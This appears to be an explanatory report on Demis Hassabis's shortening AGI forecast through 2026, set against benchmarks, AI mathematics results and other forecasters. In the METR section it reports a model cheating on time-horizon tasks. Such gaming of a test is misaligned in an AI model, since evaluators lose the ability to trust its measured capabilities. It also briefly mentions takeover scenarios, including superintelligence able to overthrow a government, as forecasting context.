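Between December 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis moved the midpoint of his AGI forecast from June 2033 to April 2029, a shift of 50 months, or a little over four years. The wait until the midpoint fell by 60 months, from 90 to 30, because ten months also passed between the two forecasts.

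Half of the revision came in the spring, before the October profile that made the headlines. The midpoint of Hassabis's forecast moved about 10 months earlier between December 2025 and February 2026, 25 months between February and May, and 15 months between May and October.

The two ends of the range moved in opposite directions, which the midpoint doesn't show. In February, the earliest date for AGI moved two months later because Hassabis still said "five" years, while the latest date moved 22 months earlier. Reporters could still fairly describe the forecast as shorter.

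Between December 2025 and October 2026, the earliest date in Hassabis's forecast moved 26 months earlier and the latest moved 74 months earlier, narrowing the range from five years to one. Taken literally, the October forecast puts AGI at least 14 months before the earliest date he gave in December.

Separating elapsed time from revision assumes that a forecaster has a particular date in mind. Hassabis did not always talk that way. He said five to ten years in March 2025 and again in January 2026, which moved the midpoint from September 2032 to July 2033, but he gave no sign that he meant to push his forecast back by ten months. He seems to have been thinking in round numbers of years until he settled on a particular date in the spring of 2026.

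That drift makes the later revision look larger. By October 2026, the midpoint was 50 months earlier than it had been in December 2025, but only 41 months earlier than in March 2025. The nine-month difference is the delay that built up between March and December while Hassabis repeated the same words.

### Other starting points

Kanchwala says the exact path of the forecast is disputed because news outlets give different earlier figures. Much of the disagreement is about which earlier forecast to measure from. Depending on that choice, the October forecast moved the date by four years, one year or not at all.

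| Starting point | Midpoint then | Months passed by October 2026 | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, three to five years | January 2029 | 21 | 3 months later |
| March 2025, five to ten years | September 2032 | 19 | 41 months earlier |
| December 2025, five to ten years | June 2033 | 10 | 50 months earlier |
| February 2026, five to eight years | August 2032 | 8 | 40 months earlier |
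| May 2026, around 2030 | Mid-2030 | 5 | About 15 months earlier |

The forecast moved roughly a year earlier, measured from the one in May. A much more exact figure isn't possible because "2030" could mean any month of that year. April 2029 is nine months before January 2030 and 20 months before December 2030.

According to the October reports, Hassabis moved from "three to five years", but they don't clearly date that range. Counted from May 2026, it has a midpoint of May 2030, and the revision is 13 months. Counted from January 2026, the midpoint is January 2030 and the revision is nine months. Either way, the profile's comparison also implies a change of about a year, although a drop from "three to five" to "two to three" sounds like more.

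Kantrowitz published Hassabis's forecast of "three to five years" on 23 January 2025, which put AGI between January 2028 and January 2030. The entire October 2026 range falls within those dates. Hassabis's estimate of the time remaining fell by 18 months while 21 months passed, so by this measure his predicted date for AGI moved three months later.

In January 2025, Hassabis told an interviewer that AGI would probably come in a period that included late 2028 and most of 2029. His view then changed, and from March 2025 until January 2026 he said in public that AGI was five to ten years away. His October 2026 forecast returned to dates he had already given in the January 2025 interview.

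December 2025 is the right starting point if the question is only how far Hassabis's public statements moved in less than a year. He gave Kantrowitz the same range in Davos a month later, but he had just added physical intelligence to his requirements for AGI. That interview is a worse starting point because part of any change measured from it could come from dropping the extra requirement.

How far his beliefs moved is a different question. The best starting point is the Lex Fridman Podcast of July 2025, where he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, because an estimate with both a probability and a date is easier to compare with a later one than a range of dates alone. If April 2029 was his new even-odds date, it had moved nine to 20 months earlier, depending again on which part of 2030 he meant. But he did not say that he now put even odds on April 2029 or any other date.

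### What a spoken range leaves out

None of the four estimates in the table of dates came with a probability. "Five to ten years" could be a likely span, with some chance of AGI before or after it, or it could run from the earliest plausible date to the latest. The second reading is hard to believe, because it implies that in October Hassabis was nearly certain AGI would arrive by October 2029, and in April he still put the chance of needing another big idea at about 50%. He also told his Stanford audience in May that there was "just huge uncertainty", though he was talking about the future of AI in general and not only about when AGI would arrive.

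People also round their numbers when they speak. If by "five" Hassabis meant anything from four to six years, and by "ten" anything from eight to twelve, the December midpoint could fall anywhere from December 2031 to December 2034. If he rounded "two" and "three" to the nearest year, the October midpoint could fall anywhere from October 2028 to October 2029. The revision would then be between about two and six years. Rounding therefore makes the figure of 50 months much less exact, but it cannot explain the whole change.

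His two speeches in New Delhi in February suggest how loose his wording could be. On Wednesday he said five to eight years, and on Thursday, as Outlook Business reported, he said "maybe within the next five years". That moved the latest date from February 2034 to February 2031. If "within five years" is treated as a range starting on the day of the speech, its midpoint is August 2028, four years earlier than Wednesday's. That is also eight months earlier than the midpoint of his October forecast, so his best-known cut would count as a delay.

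A phrase like "within five years" gives a latest date but no earliest one, so its midpoint means little. The same is true of the "very good chance" of AGI within five years that he gave Stebbings in April, so the table of dates includes neither estimate. Still, the latest dates in two speeches a day apart differ by three years, so a change in his numbers does not necessarily mean he changed his mind.

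Whether a forecast gives a range or a single date can matter just as much. A forecaster might say in December 2025 that AGI has an even chance of arriving within five years and, if it has not arrived by then, an even chance of arriving in the next five, and so on. The odds are as follows.

| By | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| December 2030 | 50% |
| December 2035 | 75% |
| December 2040 | 87.5% |

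This forecaster could honestly answer "around 2030", because AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The forecaster could also say "five to ten years", meaning an even chance within five years and a good chance within ten. That range also fits the average wait of about 7.2 years, which is close to its middle. The average is longer than five years because a few very late dates pull it up.

Both answers describe the same belief. The midpoint of the range is June 2033, but the even-odds date is December 2030, 30 months earlier. A reporter who heard "five to ten years" in December and "around 2030" in May would think the forecaster had greatly revised the forecast, even though only the wording had changed.

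This forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and only a 25% chance of arriving in five to ten. A reader who took the five-to-ten-year range as the most likely period would be misled.

In a World Economic Forum session in Davos, Hassabis stood by his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. That week he also told Kantrowitz it was five to ten years away. The two answers conflict if the range was meant to contain most of the probability. They fit together fairly well if he meant, as he may have, that AGI would become as likely as not in roughly five years and that he was fairly confident of it within ten.

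If that is how he used the range, 30 of the 50 months of revision, from June 2033 back to December 2030, come from treating the middle of a loose range as his best guess. The other 20, from December 2030 to April 2029, would be a real change in his even-odds date, and still a large one for ten months. This account is more believable than a revision of over four years because it explains how he could name 2030 in the spring while telling Stebbings that his expectations had not really changed.

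Even the 20-month figure depends on what Hassabis meant by "two to three years", because reports differ on whether he said AGI "may" or "will" arrive in that time. If the imaginary forecaster heard no news and kept the same odds, they would still give AGI a 34% chance in October 2026 of arriving within three years. They could then say AGI "may" arrive in that time without having revised their forecast.

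Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer", which confirms that he was shortening his forecast but doesn't show by how much. A single probability, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2029, would have shown more about the size of the change than either of his ranges did.

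## Whether AI progress in 2026 supports the shorter forecast

Hassabis gave no probability in October, but over the previous winter he had listed abilities that AI systems lacked. If systems were gaining those abilities, that would support a shorter forecast, whatever he meant by "two to three years". Hunt reported the Wall Street Journal profile on 21 October 2026, so later results cannot have influenced the forecast, although Hassabis may have seen some work inside Google before the public did.

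He said little that month about his evidence. InternetUA reports that he still expected AGI, unlike current models, to think consistently and offer original ideas. 24matins, drawing on his May interview with Axios, attributed the shorter forecast to progress in autonomous agents, and The Paper attributed it to Isomorphic Labs. Neither article mentions the year's mathematical discoveries or main test results, and Hassabis did not cite them in the quotations news outlets carried. The discoveries and results coincided with his forecast, but it is unclear whether they influenced it.

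### Long tasks and planning

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can finish real paid work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the work at over 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 per project. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000, an average of $600 per project.

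An agent has to complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The index's main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. There is no partial credit, so an architectural plan with one serious mistake counts as a failure.

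| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 | The Decoder |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder reports 16.1%, which differs by less than one project. Some of the increase came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, which the testers upgraded along with the models.

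Anthropic published the 41.3% result in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 19 days after Hunt's report. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The November result therefore cannot explain the October forecast, but it fits what Hassabis told Axios in May, when he asked people to imagine how useful agents would be in another year. The best score rose from 38 projects to 99 in less than six months.

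The best agent still fails at nearly six in ten projects. The projects also leave out part of the job, because a client has already decided what to make and written instructions, whereas Hassabis's complaint was about plans that run for years.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks more directly. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, though the model may need only a few minutes. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

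By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR (2026) added tasks in January and was already working on harder ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Estimates beyond that length therefore rest on very little data.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks, which made its time horizon even harder to measure. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures reliable.

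In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some early progress was less impressive than it looked on the chart, but this problem does not affect the longer tasks that matter now.

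The second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), came out on 29 November and allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some or all of the human testers failed. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts together and the doubling time stays the same.

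Hassabis gave the example of a student planning a four-year degree, and a rough extrapolation of the trend reaches tasks of that length in October 2029, the last date in his range. If a model had a 16-hour horizon in October 2026 and that horizon doubled every four months, nine doublings would bring it to about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. The match is partly luck, since starting from 71 hours would bring the date forward by about nine months. The model would also fail at half of such tasks, and a task with a clear goal is easier to plan than an education.

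METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that needed judgment than at coding.

The planning gap has narrowed a great deal. This progress is also the most likely to have influenced Hassabis, because he named agents as a reason in May, though he cited neither of these measurements.

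### Original ideas

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can find ideas people have missed. In each of three notable results from before the October profile, AI overturned something many experts had believed.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. A square grid works well for large numbers of points, since each point has four neighbours one unit away, which makes about two pairs per point.

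A better choice of unit gives more pairs. On the same grid, most points have 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about eight pairs per point. Bigger grids allow better choices, but the gain grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

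The July result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A rule is reversible if the input can always be recovered from the output. Doubling a number is reversible but squaring it is not, because 3 and −3 both give 9. In calculus, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is used to test whether a rule is reversible close to a particular input. The conjecture stated that if this quantity has the same non-zero value everywhere, the whole rule must be reversible.

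A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model showed that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. Checking it takes little more than calculating the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to have been found by brute-force search.

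The third result is about 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A computer can take each pair and look for a third number that brings the sum to zero. The work grows as the length of the list to the power of 2, so a list ten times longer needs about 100 times as much work. Computer scientists widely assumed that no method could lower that exponent by any fixed amount, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

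On 5 October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent to 1.9992 and refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened. The new method has no practical use yet. Going by the exponent alone, it saves about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers, and halving the work would require a list with far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. The result matters because it shows that a limit many researchers had relied on does not exist.

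All three results fall short of inventing a theory, but by different amounts. The Jacobian counterexample is the furthest, because it is a single object that meets a known description. The unit distance disproof is somewhat closer, because it needed a new way to arrange any number of points, which mathematicians can study and adapt. The 3SUM proof is probably the closest, because it introduced a method that people could improve and changed what a whole field believed about the limits of computing.

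Even so, a person had already written down the exact statement that the AI needed to prove or refute. Einstein had no such statement when he began working on gravity in 1907. He had to decide that the likeness between gravity and acceleration was an important clue, and later that gravity might be a matter of geometry. He didn't find the right equations until 1915, and for most of that time he had no proof or experiment to confirm that his approach was right. An AI system taking the Einstein test would have to make the same kind of choices.

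The results do suggest that Hassabis had been too cautious about AI's problem-solving. In April he guessed that AI might be a couple of years from solving something like the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis itself, made with AI, came in November, too late to affect his October forecast.

METR's November update includes a rare attempt to measure whether models can choose good questions. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and how. Its researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This evidence is limited because it relies on one organisation's staff judging one kind of research, but it is consistent with Hassabis's view that scientific taste is especially hard to automate.

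AI can now produce new ideas while answering someone else's question. It cannot yet invent the question or the theory itself, which is the gap Hassabis described.

### Consistency

The year's most dramatic test result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that people find easy. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and, without instructions, has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve every game, which makes the benchmark a good test of what Hassabis calls jaggedness.

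At first the models failed ARC-AGI-3 almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

Much of the later improvement came from letting models retain more of their earlier work. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes to how its engineers ran GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played, and the other compressed long histories to fit its context window. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

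In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules and 99.9% with similar memory features switched on, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the standard rules, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, because the number of actions reflects how much experience a player needs to learn a game.

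Astra's methods are also relevant to planning. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and kept track of objects and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented as it went. This is a simple world model of the kind Hassabis thought AI needed. The games are much easier to model than a kitchen or a company, though, because the same action in the same position always has the same result.

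In the detailed results, Astra unexpectedly scored 35.2% under the standard rules with its extra reasoning turned off and only 17.5% with a low amount of reasoning. With the memory features, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the problem probably lay in how the model used its notes.

In December, *ARC Prize 2026* reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did even better, scoring 100% with the memory features (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

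Unevenness also shows up in advanced mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), published in November, is about elliptic curves, which come from equations such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3 and y = 5. The tangent to the curve there crosses it again at another solution, x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, and similar steps lead to infinitely many more. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the others in fractions, and this curve has rank 1.

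Mathematicians do not know whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, but they relied on a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. In the same period, AI found a new way to attack 3SUM. A problem's fame, or how difficult it seems to people, therefore does not reliably predict whether AI will contribute a new idea or extend an old one.

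The consistency gap has narrowed but not closed. Models can now solve a whole class of easy puzzles they failed in the spring, but Hassabis wants a system in which experts can search for months without finding an obvious flaw, and a benchmark can rule out only the flaws its designers thought of. The September scores were public before his forecast, but there is no sign that they persuaded him.

### Continual learning

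None of these systems kept improving from experience after training ended, which is the kind of learning Hassabis had in mind. Astra adapted to a game by writing notes and rereading its own reasoning, but its weights stayed the same. The notes lasted only as long as that game, so it started the next game no more skilled than before.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, Google Research, 2025) proposes one way to let the weights change safely, using a network whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts take in what the model is currently reading, and the slow ones hold knowledge that should last. But Google published the idea in November 2025, and Hassabis said in January 2026 that nobody had solved the problem, so the paper is a poor explanation for his change of mind.

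Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation.

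Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, described that method in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They found that a network trained for a long time on one task after another gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Their method resets a small fraction of the units that contribute little at each step, so the network always has some fresh ones. This is a different problem from forgetting, because a network could stay good at learning and still overwrite what it knew. Sutton's confidence therefore goes beyond what the 2024 experiments showed. He also thinks large language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, a much lower estimate of their role than Hassabis's.

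Test-time adaptation is a more practical approach, in which a system adjusts itself to each problem. Some versions briefly train the model's weights on a puzzle's worked examples before the model answers. Faisal credits the method with part of the progress in the ARC Prize competition, whose results came out on 4 December. The winning score on an earlier set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

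This is real learning after release, but it avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is keeping every change without losing old skills or picking up bad habits. An assistant that learned from its user for a year would have to do that. Here, engineers can throw away the adjusted weights after each puzzle and go back to the original model, so it does not matter if the adjusted model has forgotten something.

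Continual learning is still an open problem. Notes, larger memories and frequent new models may make it less important for ordinary work, which would help explain how agents improved so much without it. But an AI system that cannot build up skill from its own experience lacks an ability every healthy person has, so it would not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI. In October, 24matins still listed continual learning first among the obstacles he had named in the spring.

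### AI speeding up AI research

Faster research could shorten the forecast even if every gap on Hassabis's list were still open, because researchers would need less time to close them. He mentioned such a speed-up in May.

Anthropic estimated in a September post on the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The post came out before the October profile, but there is no sign that Hassabis relied on it.

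The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They rate a project from its record, which may include every line that Claude wrote but not the conversation in which a researcher had the idea. They may also favour work that resembles their own. If the same model rated both months with a steady bias, the measured increase would be more reliable than either month's figure. Even then, some of the increase might come from researchers giving Claude many small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

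The 26% is also the share of work that Claude leads, not the increase in research speed. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, so the lab would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because projects wait for computing power.

On 5 November, METR followed with an outside assessment of Anthropic. It had unusual access to the company and found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR could publish its main conclusions freely,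 but both it and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

A smaller effect than that would be enough to explain Hassabis's latest revision. In May he expected AGI in about 2030, which by October was some 45 months away. The middle of his October range was 30 months away. Doing the same remaining research one and a half times as fast as he had assumed would shorten 45 months to 30. He did not give this explanation, and he had already noticed some speed-up by May, so only a further increase would justify a new date.

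Google DeepMind was reporting such an increase by the end of November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models. This is close to what Hassabis had called "soft" self-improvement in May, because scientists are still in charge, so the stronger term does not show that the labs had gone beyond it. Kavukcuoglu also had a product to promote. Still, Google's releases had become faster since the summer's delays.

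### The state of each ability in December 2026

| Ability | Public before 21 October | Published later | Connection to the forecast | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks and planning | 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index | 41.3% on the same index | Hassabis cited agents in May, and 24matins cited them in October | Narrowed |
| Memory | Retained reasoning tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 score | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with memory features | Coincided | Narrowed |
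| Consistency | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard rules | Quanta's report on elliptic curves | Coincided | Narrowed |
| Inventing theories | Unit distance, Jacobian and 3SUM results | Riemann hypothesis; no useful AI-designed evaluations | Coincided | Open |
| Continual learning | New network designs | Test-time adaptation in the ARC Prize | Coincided | Open |

AI-assisted research is not in the table because it was never one of the gaps. This research is under way, and Hassabis cited it in May, but people still direct it.

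Progress in 2026 is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than Hassabis did in December 2025. Agents improved faster than a forecast of five to ten years would suggest, and AI began to speed up AI research. The evidence for a range only one year wide is much weaker. Nobody can measure progress towards inventing theories or learning continuously well enough to predict when AI will be able to do either, and a system with the other abilities but not these two would not meet his definition of AGI. The forecast of two to three years therefore depends on researchers, or the AI systems working with them, solving both problems by October 2029.

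## How other forecasts compare, and the reasons for doubt

Like Hassabis, many people who follow AI closely shortened their AGI forecasts in 2026. His October dates are still later than those of his main rivals, and about twenty years earlier than the typical answer in the best-known expert survey. Some of that spread comes from different definitions of AGI, and the rest from different expectations of how fast progress will be.

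### The heads of rival labs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects the turning point for AGI between 2026 and 2027, according to 程, who compared Hassabis's forecast with others in October. Amodei's dates have hardly changed since early 2025, so the gap between the two forecasts narrowed almost entirely because Hassabis moved his earlier. The midpoint of Amodei's range is about the start of 2027. The midpoint of Hassabis's range was almost six and a half years later than that in December 2025, and a little over two years later by October 2026.

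OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, but left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. A fuller account of the briefing, quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, makes his claim look more tentative. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said only that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun.

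His colleagues seem to have used the word "AGI" differently. Three days later, the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that OpenAI executives considered AGI 80% complete and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The 80% is an estimate of how much of the work is done, not the probability of success, and it is hard to reconcile with AGI having already arrived.

### Forecasters who watch the labs

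The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts shifted rather like Hassabis's. In December 2025, while he was saying AGI was five to ten years away, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's authors, had moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group's dates became only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

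The big change came on 10 November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best human team in the world and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives AI a 35–65% chance of beating top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

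Their main reason was METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR thought the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

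The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Hassabis in 2024, also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

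Patel's argument concerns the gap that Hassabis considers hardest to close. He accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields of mathematics. But in September AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, without that ability. In mathematics, Patel argues, a new concept usually matters more than the answer to any one problem. For AI labs the answer matters more, because they mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by running it. AI could therefore take over AI research while lacking scientific taste.

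If Patel is right, the ability to invent theories could arrive last, and machines without it could do much of the work of building it. The second claim is doubtful because a lab can quickly measure whether a new recipe makes training cheaper, but has no quick way to measure whether a model has become better at choosing scientific questions.

Some people who took METR's assessment seriously did not go as far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

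### Slower forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Hassabis's own lab, Google DeepMind, has one of the best-argued slower forecasts, giving a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. He debated Kokotajlo on 27 November in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario a lab's chips and data stay fixed, but recursive self-improvement uses them so efficiently that the lab might make ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not within three years. Erdil gives it 10–20%, because he does not think the evidence so far justifies much confidence that the feedback loop would last that long.

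Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he expected AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does in about 2045. If he meant roughly the same thing by "full automation" in November 2026, his date has also moved about five years earlier, only slightly more than the middle of Hassabis's range moved.

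The longest forecasts come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute polled them between 20 April and 11 May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

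The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, so their overall chances were lower, at only about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050. The question asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it first existed.

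The panel answered before most of the year's big results, so it is fairer to compare its forecast with the one Hassabis gave that spring, which was AGI around 2030. The two forecasts are still about 20 years apart.

Some well-known researchers are also doubtful. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September that superintelligence might take another five to ten years. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's first large neural-network project, does not know when AGI will come but is sure that current benchmarks could not detect it. Yann LeCun hopes that within five years, at best, the field can show that it is on the right path.

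| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | September 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | Already here | Fried |
| Dario Amodei | October 2026 (reported) | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2026 to 2027 | 程 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
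| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Patel |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
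| AI experts | April to May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

### Definition or speed

Brockman and Hassabis disagree mostly about what counts as AGI. Both spoke after seeing what GPT-6 Astra could do, and Brockman thought it might qualify. It does not meet Hassabis's standard, because it cannot keep learning after training and has not invented a deep scientific theory. Even if they agreed about all of Astra's abilities, they could still date AGI's arrival two or three years apart.

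Different definitions probably also explain part of the gap between Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts, since Amodei's standard of "almost all tasks" is looser. Both men could be right if the last few weaknesses take a year or two longer to fix than the rest.

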